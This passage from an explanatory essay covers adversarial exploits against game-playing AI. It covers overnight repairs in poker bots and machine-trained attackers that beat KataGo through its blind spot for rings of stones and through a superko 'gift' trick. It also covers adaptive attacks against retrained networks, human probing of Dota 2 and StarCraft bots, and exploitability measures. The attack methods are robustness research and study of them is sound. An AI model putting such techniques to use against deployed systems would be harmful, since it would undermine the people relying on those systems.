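But Claudico was also weaker in other ways. It calculated live only in the last round, did not recalculate after each bet, and treated some hands that should be played differently as identical. Brown estimated that the live calculation in Libratus was about 1,000 times as demanding. In tests before the 2017 match, Libratus beat Claudico by 0.10 to 0.12 big blinds per hand, a larger margin than the professionals had achieved against it.

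Simple subtraction would have put Libratus only about 10 to 30 ahead of the professionals, and its developers did expect a small edge. Brown said the result was much larger because the developers had underestimated how much of the professionals' 2015 win came from exploiting particular weaknesses in Claudico. For example, Claudico often just matched the big blind as its first action, and the professionals profited by raising whenever it did. The professionals couldn't find enough such weaknesses in Libratus. That supports the view that exploits mattered a great deal in both matches, but it doesn't show which weaknesses Libratus never had and which it repaired.

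Claudico's developers changed it once during its match, removing the large bets from its last-round play partway through. They had noticed that it chose the wrong hands for its largest bluffs. A good hand for a huge bluff contains a card that makes the opponent's strongest hands less likely, and Claudico's live calculation did not fully account for this. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the professionals' own analysis, those bets had been making money for the program. Removing them may therefore have lost Claudico chips, even though the flaw was real.

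A team also repaired its program during the best-known match between a person and a computer. IBM's chess program Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him in a six-game rematch in 1997. The rules of the rematch let IBM's team modify the program between games, and the team corrected weaknesses that earlier games had exposed. A weakness Kasparov found in one game might therefore be gone by the next, much as if the program had repaired itself. But people decided what was wrong with Deep Blue and what to change, whereas Libratus selected and computed its repairs without human judgment.

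Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's 2019 program for six-player poker, shows how well a strong program can do against professionals, apparently without repairs between sessions. Like Libratus, it recalculated its strategy during hands, but the account of its design describes no overnight repairs during the experiment. When the developers discuss whether play changed over time, they mention only the humans, whereas they had written that both sides adapted in the Libratus match.

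One copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of thirteen that included all four who had lost to Libratus. Over 10,000 hands, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 and a p-value of 0.028. In a separate experiment, two other professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

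A program can therefore beat professionals without repairing itself between sessions, at least for a while. However, Pluribus's opponents had much less opportunity to find its weaknesses. They played 10,000 hands, only slightly more than the nearly 9,000 that Libratus played in its first two days, before the professionals had made their strongest challenge. Pluribus's opponents also changed from day to day, and the organisers asked them not to discuss the experiment with anyone until it was over, whereas Libratus's opponents in Pittsburgh met every evening to compare notes.

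### Why Libratus could repair these weaknesses

Libratus's repairs added responses to bet sizes that were missing from its blueprint. Its developers knew before the match that most bet sizes were missing, but they didn't know which omissions would matter. The size of each bet by a professional, and the point in the hand when it was made, then identified a gap exactly. The program could compute a good response overnight with the same kind of algorithm that had produced the rest of its strategy.

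Claudico's bluffing problem lacked the last two of these advantages. The developers understood the fault, but no single opponent bet revealed it, and fixing it properly required a better way to distinguish between hands. Removing the large bets was quicker, but that also removed the profitable ones.

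## Do exploits depend on frozen weights?

The gaps that Libratus repaired were easy to locate, because each unusual bet by a professional showed which bet size was missing. A Go network has nothing like a list of bet sizes to check for gaps. Players had used KataGo widely since 2019, but the team that attacked it knew of nobody who had previously exploited its blind spot for rings of stones. Other Go programs shared this blind spot, and retraining KataGo stopped the original attack but not new versions of it.

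### Training an attacker against a fixed copy

Wang and colleagues only had to give KataGo's network positions of their choice and read its output, which includes a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. They did not need to see the network's weights. Anyone can query the network this way, because KataGo is free to download.

Strong Go programs usually learn by playing both sides of a game. The attacking program instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The prediction was rough because it assumed KataGo would choose a move without searching. A more exact version simulated KataGo's whole search at every step, but this multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used.

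An attacker that starts with random weights loses almost every game against a strong program, so it has few wins to learn from. The team therefore first trained the attacker against an early, weak KataGo network and switched to a later one whenever the attacker was winning often enough. These older networks were available because the KataGo project publishes its entire training history. After the attacker reached the strongest network, the team gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

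A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first exploit this process produced was to get KataGo to pass when the scoring rules for computer Go made the attacker the winner. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 days on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The team fixed the flaw by hand with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all of 1,000 games. A second round of training, against the repaired copy, produced the ring trick.

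Training the ring attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired copy playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original network at 4,096 visits (positions examined before each move), which the team judged to be much stronger than the best human players. The attacker used only 600 visits, and giving it more did not help, which suggests that it was not winning by reading further ahead.

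A frozen target made this search easier. An attack on an early KataGo network worked poorly against later ones, and the finished attacker did well against a network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but badly against an even earlier one. Ordinary training had changed which attacks worked, even though it was not meant as a defence. The attacker did adapt to new opponents during its own training, but the team switched opponents only when the attacker was ready. It would not have had that time to prepare against a program that changed on its own schedule.

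### Why rings mislead the network

Wu suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties twice. This error would matter most in a capturing race, where two groups surround each other and the one with fewer liberties usually dies. If a ring has 6 liberties and the stones around it have 8, the ring should lose. But a network that counts the ring's liberties twice would get 12 and rate the ring as safely ahead.

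Counting correctly on a loop requires a record of which points have already been counted. Wu compares the fault to a common programming error, in which a routine that explores a set of connected points does not check where it has already been. Keeping this record would use some of the neural network's capacity, and it rarely helps in ordinary games. Small rings cause no trouble because the ring of stones around a single empty point is very common and a few layers of the network are enough to process the whole ring.

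The best evidence for this account comes from editing positions. Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a ring but the group inside stayed surrounded. KataGo stopped misjudging them, so the ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activity was much the same at the 25th layer but differed sharply in a few places at the 26th. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the activity in those places in much the same way as breaking the ring did. These results show roughly where the network treats rings differently, but not that it counts liberties there.

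Wu gave a broader explanation in a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent cannot fill. An eye is false if the opponent can capture some of the stones around it. A common rule of thumb treats an eye as false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a group that forms a loop can survive on two eyes that look false by this rule, because the stones around each eye stay connected through the rest of the loop. Wu thinks the network has learned several rules like this, which work for ordinary groups but not for looped ones. Wu also said that people are not entirely sure why networks make the mistake.

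### Using the exploit on other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, on two other programs that play better than any human. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

Though small, these numbers are high for an attacker that loses to weak amateurs. In the discussion with Wu, a member of the attacking team pointed out that someone who beat the world's top-ranked player 3.5% of the time would rank among the best 250 players in the world. The attacker was also at a disadvantage in these games because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and the predictions were often wrong.

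The other programs appear to have had the same blind spot, just as badly. Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions with rings, and all three were very wrong about who was winning. Wu thought the attacker's win rates against them were low mainly because it had trained against KataGo alone. The attacker has to get its opponent to build a ring before it can capture one, and programs prefer different moves.

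An exploit of this kind therefore has two parts: the moves that lead a program into a losing position, and the program's misjudgement of that position. The moves are fitted to how that program plays, so changing its weights can make them fail. The misjudgement may be common to many programs, and someone who understands it can work out new moves for a new opponent, as Pelrine did against Leela Zero. Changing a program's weights could thus defeat an attacker that repeats moves that worked before, but leave the misjudgement uncorrected.

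### Retraining from December 2022 to May 2024

KataGo began training on rings in mid-December 2022, using hand-written positions in 0.08% of its training games. This is a form of *adversarial training*, in which a system trains on attacks against it to learn to withstand them. As Go players online found other arrangements of rings that KataGo misjudged, the project added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

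The repair worked against the attack it was designed for. The original attacker's results declined steadily over the following months, and it won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used 32 visits per move. Even without search, the same network won 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacking team's website.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against retrained KataGo networks. This made it an *adaptive attack*, meaning one developed against the system's current defenses. After another 1,155 processor-days, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

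Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training. A newly adapted ring attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They also trained an attacker that exploited a different weakness with the "gift" attack, and reported both attacks to the KataGo project. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then adapted the ring attacker again, and it won 56% of games against a May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

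| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Adapted ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Adapted ring attacker | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Gift attacker | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Second adapted ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
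| December 2023 | Second adapted ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Third adapted ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues report that adapting the ring attacker raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute the defence used. As the table shows, the rate depends heavily on the network and on how long it searches. The table does not show whether KataGo became easier or harder to beat over time, because the attackers had different amounts of training. Some of the samples are also small, and the 17.5% represents seven wins in 40 games.

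The original attacker's way of building and capturing a ring stopped working once KataGo's weights changed, so that exploit depended on frozen weights, but ring attacks as a class still worked after every repair. Each adapted attacker started from the weights of an earlier one, so it kept what earlier attackers had learned about rings, just as KataGo kept its added positions.

There is some evidence that attacks needed more training after the repairs. Wang and colleagues found that a day of training raised the attacker's win rate less against the retrained network than against the original. They thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make an attack infeasible. The later experiments don't rule this out, but a further year of such training had not achieved it by May 2024.

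### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues looked for a weakness other than rings by taking an early version of the attacker, from before it had learned the ring trick, and training it against the December 2023 network. This took 6% of the compute that had gone into KataGo. The new attacker won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they consider the program superhuman.

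The attack uses a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board. KataGo has one stone in an area where the attacker's group is about to die, and needlessly adds a second stone next to it. The attacker captures both. KataGo could normally take back the capturing stone, but the rule forbids this because it would return the board to how it was before KataGo added the second stone. The attacker uses the extra move to make its group safe.

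*Positional adversarial training*, a page of sample games from the same team, follows one such game move by move. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. At move 206 it began offering pairs of stones, which did no harm at first. At move 344 another gift brought a dead group back to life, and a similar one at move 366 decided the game.

KataGo had all the information it needed to avoid this, because it trains with superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing. But superko very rarely affects the best move, so training may have done little to teach the network when it does. A year of training on rings had done nothing to fix this second weakness, and nobody knew it needed repair until an attacker had trained against that network.

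### How far search protects the program

KataGo can also defend itself by searching for longer, with no change to its weights. The gift attack is much less effective at higher visit counts. In this attack, KataGo gives up two stones, the attacker captures them, and KataGo cannot recapture. Because the mistake shows within three moves, a somewhat longer search is likely to find it.

A ring can become impossible to save long before it is captured. Every search stops at some point and relies on the network to evaluate the positions it has reached. If the network misevaluates rings, the search finds the error only along lines that it follows to the capture or close to it. In a sample game from *Positional adversarial training*, the May 2024 network completed its ring at move 198 and could no longer save it, but the attacker did not capture it until move 233. The attacker had also connected its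 own surrounding stones so that they had plenty of liberties. The team suspects that this helps because KataGo then has to search further ahead to detect the danger while it can still escape.

Wang and colleagues found that increasing the original network's search from 4,096 visits to a million lowered the attacker's win rate from 97% to 82%. Few people would ever run a program with that much search, since ELF OpenGo used only about a tenth as much in its games against professionals.

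Extra search helped KataGo more after it had trained on rings. The second adapted attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when the December 2023 network searched 16 times as many positions, reaching 65,536 visits. This is possibly because a network with some understanding of rings recognises the danger a few moves earlier, so the search doesn't have to reach the capture. But the third adapted attacker, which builds larger rings, won more than half its games against the same number of visits. An opponent can therefore train against deeper search as well as against new weights.

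### A different kind of network

All the programs that people had beaten with rings used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points on the board. Wu's account of liberty counting depends on this design. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a single layer can pass information between any two points, so information about a ring does not have to travel round it. Wu said in 2023 that a transformer might or might not do better and that nobody Wu knew had tried one in Go.

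Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a neural network design originally made for images, and trained it for 563 processor-days. The program learned only from games against itself, so it could not have picked up the blind spot from KataGo's games. At 32,768 visits, it was about as strong as the best human professionals.

The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, beat this one in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After adapting to it, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards, where information has much less distance to cover than on the standard 19 by 19. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution was not the cause of the weakness, though they allowed that a much deeper transformer might not have it. They suspect self-play instead, because a program whose only opponent shares its habits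 may never learn to attack rings, and so may never need to defend them.

An experiment at Academia Sinica in Taiwan complicates both explanations. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned Go from a million games between strong human players. The researchers took 24 positions from KataGo's games against the original attacker, each with a ring already on the board, and had each network play every position 30 times against that attacker. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the mixed one lost 24%.

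Neither network had learned Go by self-play, yet one of them still lost most of its games, so self-play is not necessary for the blind spot, at least in programs weaker than KataGo. Training games with too few rings may be enough to cause it, whoever played them. The design of the network evidently matters too, since both networks were trained on the same games. But Ju and colleagues used an attacker that had not adapted to either network. Against KataGo, the same attacker's win rate had dropped to zero and then recovered with more training, so the 24% is weak evidence of how the mixed network would do against an opponent that had trained against it.

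### Why each repair covered so little

Wu's explanation is that there are too many kinds of ring. The Go Magic interview lists some factors that decide a capturing race between ordinary groups: how many liberties each side has, how many they share, whether either group has an eye and how large it is, and whether a repeating capture is involved. Sometimes three or four groups fight at once. A race involving a ring can vary in all these ways and in the ring's size and shape.

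As a rough calculation, suppose that ring fights differ in eight respects, each with three possible values. That gives 3^8, or 6,561, combinations. KataGo's website reported about 133,000 new training games in one week of 2026 (KataGo, 2026). If 0.3% of them started from ring positions, that would be about 400 games a week, and each combination would be a starting point about once every 16 weeks. Combinations can also come up later in a game, and a network does not need to see them all if it can generalise from one to another. But the experiments suggest that KataGo's network generalises poorly between rings. Tseng and colleagues observed that the variants their attackers found look only subtly different to people, who find them all about equally easy to handle.

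Self-play normally fills in the missing cases. A program that often loses a certain kind of fight gets practice at it, because its opponent, the same program, keeps starting such fights. Rings almost never occur in ordinary games, so the program gets regular practice with them only from positions that people have thought of adding.

By the time of the Go Magic interview, KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but Wu called the problem "still unsolved" as a matter of research. The problem can persist despite this improvement because an attacker chooses which positions to aim for. If retraining had corrected 99% of the 6,561 combinations in the example, about 65 would remain, and a trained attacker needs only one that it can reach reliably.

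A participant in the discussion with Wu suggested a different way for repairs to fail. A network that cannot recognize rings in general might learn to treat them as dangerous only in the top left corner, where an attacker has been building them. The attacker would then move to the top right, and the network would forget the first defense while learning the second, so the cycle could repeat indefinitely. The experiments so far fit Wu's account better. When Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and repair for nine rounds, the repaired program kept beating the earlier attackers but lost to new variants.

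Repairs do last when a weakness is narrow enough. Go programs used to mishandle a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger, and KataGo's developers fixed this by training it on hand-made positions from that opening. The transformer program had no such training. According to *Vision transformer*, another page from the attacking team, it fell behind in the flying dagger against the professional Ryan Li and lost. It won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid the opening. The flying dagger always begins with the same few moves in a corner, so a developer can collect most of the positions that matter.

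Wu had a similar success with a famous whole-board problem from an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. Wu told Go Magic that ordinary Go programs are "basically hopeless" at it because it involves a huge group of stones that looks immediately capturable but isn't. Wu trained a version of KataGo that started every game from that position. Within about half a week, it was finding promising moves that Wu had not seen in any earlier analysis. KataGo's type of network can evidently learn very strange positions when its training concentrates on them. Ring attacks are harder to repair because the attacker chooses which strange position comes next.

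### Targets that keep changing

Every attacker in these experiments, including those that beat retrained networks, trained against frozen copies. KataGo kept training throughout, but each network it released was a fixed file that the attacking team could download and practise against for as long as it liked. The adaptation in 2023 took 1,155 processor-days, or about 12 days on a hundred processors, while the repairs took months to have their full effect. At those speeds, an attacker has time to catch up with a network even though the program keeps training.

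If repairs took hours, the attacker would have less time to exploit each weakness it found. Tseng and colleagues did not test a program that learned during the attack. Such a program might do well against an attacker that depends on its exact habits, since the attacker would have to keep relearning how to lead it into a ring. The attacker also could no longer play the same unchanged opponent thousands of times.

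Repairing weaknesses faster would not be enough if each loss taught the program about only one kind of ring. An opponent who understood rings in general could then move on to the next kind, and the program would lose a game to each new one. Libratus could apply what it learned from one bet size to all similar sizes. KataGo's repairs would need to generalise in the same way before making them faster helped much.

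KataGo has changed a great deal since these tests. KataGo (2026) announced a strong new network in March 2026 and a larger, "very strong" one in April. By September the main training run had moved to transformers, according to a later update from KataGo (2026). Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against any of these networks, so the May 2024 network is the latest one whose resistance to a new attacker is known. The newer networks have trained on more ring positions, and the Taiwanese results suggest that transformer layers could help. But the earlier transformer also looked safe, losing 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, until that attacker was trained further against it.

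## How fast do human opponents find weaknesses?

A machine search took thousands of processor-days to find KataGo's ring weakness. People searching by hand have sometimes found a weakness in a strong game program within a day and sometimes missed one for years. Their searches differed greatly in how many people took part, how long they had and whether anyone organised the effort.

| Program | Who searched | Games | First repeatable way to win | Could the program change? |
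|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (poker, 2017) | 4 professionals | 120,000 hands in 20 days | None that lasted | Yes, overnight |
| One-on-one Dota 2 bot (2017) | Visitors to a tournament | Over 1,000 | During the event | Between matches with professionals |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2, 2019) | 3,193 teams | 7,257 | Within 78 hours | No |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II, 2018–19) | 2 professionals | 11 | None, but one win | A different version each game |
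| Open Go programs (to 2022) | Players worldwide | Unknown | None using rings | Only through new releases |

### Poker professionals and Libratus

The four professionals played about 6,000 hands a day between them and tested each evening's ideas the next day. Kim told TribLive that they were "literally one step behind Libratus every day", which suggests four experts could find something worth trying in a single evening.

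Some of the weaknesses the professionals pursued did not exist, so Kim's remark isn't a reliable measure of how fast they found real ones. If they did find one real weakness a day, and each repair took a day, an average of one would have been unrepaired at any time. To have more to exploit at once, they would have needed to find weaknesses faster or find ones that the program could not repair overnight.

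### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a hero. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base, and towers defend it. The AI company OpenAI began with a program for a simpler version with one hero on each side. The program learned mainly by playing against itself, and it used only a few dozen sets of items that its developers had approved.

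OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a week in August when leading players tested the bot. On Monday it won eight of nine games against three current and former professionals. It lost the other game to Pajkatt, who bought an item called a magic wand unusually early, lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand.

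The developers added Pajkatt's items to the approved list and continued training. By Thursday, the bot had learned to cast spells from where its opponent couldn't see them, which stops the opponent's wand from charging. The developers had not known about this rule. Pajkatt's purchase had exposed a missing option, much as an unusual bet did for Libratus, and the usual training method could find a response once the developers added it.

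All three of Monday's opponents had predicted that Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, would work out how to beat the bot. On Thursday Sumail lost to it 6–0 and called it unbeatable, but he won two of three games against the previous day's version. Nine games are too few to show how much one day of changes helped, but they suggest that the older version was beatable. Sumail might have learned to beat it consistently if it had stayed in use.

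The rapid retraining also caused problems. On Wednesday a new version kept losing health early in the game, because it had learned to bait copies of itself into attacking. The developers used Monday's version for that part of the game and finished the change twenty minutes before the next professional arrived.

OpenAI also let visitors to The International, the game's main championship, try to beat the bot by any means possible. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, notes that they faced an older version. In more than 1,000 games, they found three ways to win:

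- A player could get the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as the creeps appeared. Eventually dozens were following the player around the map, and the bot's tower fell.
- Two items gave a player a large speed advantage at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, but the player then had to use the lead to get a second.
- Very skilled players could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

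The creep trick is the clearest exploit, since it lets the player avoid fighting the bot almost entirely. The last method depends much more on the player's skill. OpenAI thought it could fix all three the same way as the wand problem. But for the full game, it wanted a program that could handle strange situations it had not seen before.

### OpenAI Five's public matches

OpenAI's program for the full game, OpenAI Five, won two games of a public match in August 2018 but lost the third. According to OpenAI (2018), the audience had deliberately chosen bad heroes for it. It lost two more games later that month, to stronger players. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training compute.

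OG's N0tail still thought the program had exploitable flaws. Irpan quotes N0tail predicting that the team would win at least one game in five, and would be winning "very very reliably" if it could play fifty. Before retiring the program from competition, OpenAI opened it to the public for 78 hours. Irpan expected somebody to find a simple trick for beating it, and thought the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

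*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's Dota 2 program won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games between them. OpenAI counted 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins for the program, and without them its win rate was 99.0%. The developers had turned learning off, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so every team faced the same version.

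Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, got the first human win after 459 games and a little over six hours, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that another team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, or attacking in several parts of the map at once.

A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had probably found a method that worked most of the time. A flaw in the program seems more likely than a team far better than the world champions, since OG had just lost both of its games. Still, split-pushing is an ordinary tactic, and the team may simply have been very strong. Berner and colleagues note that the program relied heavily on large group fights, which split-pushing tends to avoid.

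The method did not spread widely, although OpenAI's Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue every weakness. WIN.gg reports that only three teams won in the first 1,000 games. If each won once, people won 0.3% of those games and 0.6% of the rest, or about 0.5% of the rest if the ten-game streak is excluded. Brockman concluded that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

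Skill also mattered more than Irpan had expected. The players who beat the program had an average rating of about 6,500, while more than half of all players in 2017 were rated below 3,000. Although many people took part, they played far less than the program did in training. According to GamesBeat, the program's games against people totaled 10.7 years of game time, about as much as it generated in 12 minutes of training against itself.

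### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that its program, AlphaStar, beat the professional TLO 5–0 and then, on December 19, 2018, beat MaNa, a stronger player with the same type of army, 5–0. DeepMind had trained a league of different versions against one another and used a different one in each game. A trick that worked in one game could therefore fail in the next, even though no version learned anything during the match.

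MaNa won an exhibition game the following month against a prototype that had trained for only seven days. Unlike the earlier versions, it had to move a camera around the map to see what was happening. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) attributes the win to careful scouting and an army of Immortals, powerful units that overcame the program's large force of Stalkers.

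MaNa said afterwards that AlphaStar's worst habit was failing to move on from basic units. After he and TLO had watched all ten earlier games, TLO agreed that AlphaStar's choice of units looked like a weakness. Using a new version for each game would not protect AlphaStar if every version had the same habit.

MaNa's one win against AlphaStar does not show that he had a repeatable exploit. David Silver, one of AlphaStar's developers, thought MaNa had found a weakness but could not say whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training or something else. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, said it would be good for AlphaStar to adapt to new opponents instead of "freezing" its weights.

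### Could people have found the ring trick unaided?

In a 2023 discussion of the Go attack, one commenter argued that people could have found it without a machine. A group of players looking for flaws would probably have included circular groups among their best 1,000 ideas. If each idea took a week to test, 100 good players could test them all in ten weeks. The commenter thought the main difficulty would be morale, because a player discouraged by weeks of failure might not notice an idea that worked.

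Gwern Branwen thought it unlikely that people would have found the ring trick. Open programs such as Leela Zero had been available for about six years, and many of their users were interested in tactics that work against computers. None had found the trick, either by looking for it or by making big circles for fun.

Branwen also argued that people tend to find the same flaws. If ten people each independently noticed half of the flaws in a piece of software, all ten would miss only about one flaw in 1,000. In practice, software that experts have reviewed for decades still contains many flaws. Automated tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, often find flaws that every human reviewer missed.

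The ten-week estimate assumes that a tester would recognise a good idea within a week, but Kellin Pelrine's later experience suggests otherwise. According to *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with one version of the ring attack, despite knowing that it worked and having a machine's games to study. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have only a 40% chance of winning at least once. A tester with no evidence that rings were a weakness could easily have given up.

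The attacking team almost stopped even its machine search before it succeeded. Adam Gleave, a member of the team, recalled that they considered cancelling the training run after repairing KataGo's passing flaw. They let it continue because they had spare processors, and a few days later the attacker began to win.

However, people who used the programs during those six years were not necessarily searching for weaknesses. Wu estimated that a notable large ring comes up in top professional play only once every few years, so ordinary games would rarely have revealed the problem. Players already knew about weaknesses closer to ordinary play, including the flying dagger opening. Programs also used to misjudge ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board by threatening to capture it at every move.

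People also found more examples once they knew what to look for. In the discussion with Wu, the attacking team pointed to an online video of ring positions that misled two Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, as well as KataGo. The hard part was apparently suspecting that rings were a weakness. An organised search might have revealed this, but probably not within the commenter's timeframe.

### People using exploits that machines found

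Learning an exploit from a machine can be much faster than discovering it. Pelrine tried all three attacks that the team's programs had developed against retrained KataGo networks, and the results varied widely. Each of these human wins was against the December 2023 network:

| Date of win | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Gift | 1 | Several failed at 256 and 512 visits |
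| May 2024 | Second adapted ring attack | 512 | More than 20 |
| July 2024 | Third adapted ring attack, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 3 |

The gift attack was the hardest to use against a program that searched. Pelrine could set up the right position, but KataGo did not offer the stones. The team suspects that the machine attacker also balances the value of moves elsewhere on the board, so that KataGo favors the gift but does not search far enough to find the danger. People cannot easily judge that balance, which must be more exact when KataGo searches more.

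The second ring attack required a distraction. In Pelrine's failed attempts, KataGo detected the threat to its ring in time to save it. In the winning game, Pelrine made a move that both threatened to cut off a valuable group of stones attached to the ring and brought the ring closer to capture. KataGo gave up the attached stones and then played elsewhere, so it lost the ring as well.

For the July win, Pelrine combined the larger ring with two features that had helped in earlier attacks, although the machine's games showed that neither was essential. The team thinks people might also be able to use this attack against deeper search. But Pelrine played against the December network, to compare the attack's difficulty with that of the earlier ones, so the win does not show that a person could beat the May 2024 network, which had trained against more of those earlier attacks.

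Wu noticed that people also use the exploit differently from the machine attacker. The machine often makes mistakes even when it is winning, because the program it trained against is unlikely to punish them, though a different program might. Human players are usually less reliable at first because they have practised less, but once ahead they try to remove every chance of a comeback. Wu thought the human approach would transfer better between programs.

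People have learned from strong programs in other games too. OpenAI says a semi-professional who tested its Dota 2 bot surprised Arteezy, a top professional, with a strategy learned from the bot. When MaNa beat AlphaStar, he copied its practice of building extra workers, which helped when the program attacked them.

Some participants in the discussion with Wu doubted that a win should count as a human victory if a machine found the exploit. One compared it to beating the chess champion Magnus Carlsen after practising millions of times against a perfect simulation of him. Another replied that players already use computers to prepare for opponents, and would happily use a winning move that a computer had found. The program still loses the game and needs the same repair, whether or not the win counts as human.

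The time a person needs to find an exploit can therefore depend mostly on computing power. If the 2,223 processor-days spent finding the original ring attack could be divided evenly among 1,000 processors, the search would take a little over two days. A player might then need a few games to several dozen to learn the attack. But such a search requires a copy of the program, or at least the ability to query it many times. The people who played Libratus, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had to learn from a limited number of games, so their results do not show how long those programs would have withstood a machine-assisted search.

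## Can a system find its own weaknesses first?

A machine search for exploits requires a copy of the target, which its developer always has. Developers can therefore look for weaknesses before release and train the system on whatever they find. In *self-auditing*, a system or its training process searches for the system's weaknesses before an opponent uses them. Self-auditing matters most in contests that a single exploit can decide.

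### Why self-play leaves blind spots

A Go program that learns by playing itself gets practice at the fights it loses, but it can miss weaknesses because both sides misjudge the same positions. Surrounding a ring of stones takes many moves that gain nothing until the capture. If the network rates rings as safe, it gives those moves a low rating, and the program rarely tries them. Its own rings then survive, which seems to confirm that they were safe.

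Random exploration is unlikely to break this pattern. If an attack takes ten unusual moves and the program tries each one 5% of the time, the whole sequence would come up about once in 10 trillion attempts. Real attacks allow some variation, which improves the odds, but an attack would also have to succeed many times for the program to learn from it.

Self-play is not the only way to acquire a blind spot, but it gives neither player much reason to expose one.

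Self-play can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts by always playing rock and trains only against its latest version will switch to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the last is as easy to exploit as the first.

### Measuring exploitability with a trained opponent

One remedy is to hold the program fixed and train a separate opponent solely to beat it, as KataGo's attackers did. The opponent that does this as well as possible is called a *best response*. If u(π, β) is the average result of strategy π against opponent β, and v is the average result that an optimal strategy can guarantee, then

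exploitability of π = v − (the lowest u(π, β) that any opponent β can force).

If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, v is 0.5. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won 3% of its games against the original ring attacker, so its exploitability at that setting was at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. Nobody can compute a true best response in a game as large as Go, so a trained attacker gives only a lower bound, and a better attacker might exist.

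By this measure, an attacker's 40% win rate does not prove that a program has a flaw, because even an optimal program can lose half its games to a perfect opponent. The wins may still reveal a flaw if the attacker otherwise plays too badly to be expected to win any games, as the original ring attacker did.

### Growing a population of strategies

Training one best response finds one weakness. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed a way to keep going, called *policy-space response oracles*. A policy is a strategy, and the oracle is whatever method finds a best response, usually a training run. The procedure repeats three steps:

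1. Play every strategy in a collection against every other and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it, which gives a mixture of strategies that nothing in the collection can beat on average.
3. Train a best response to that mixture and add it to the collection.

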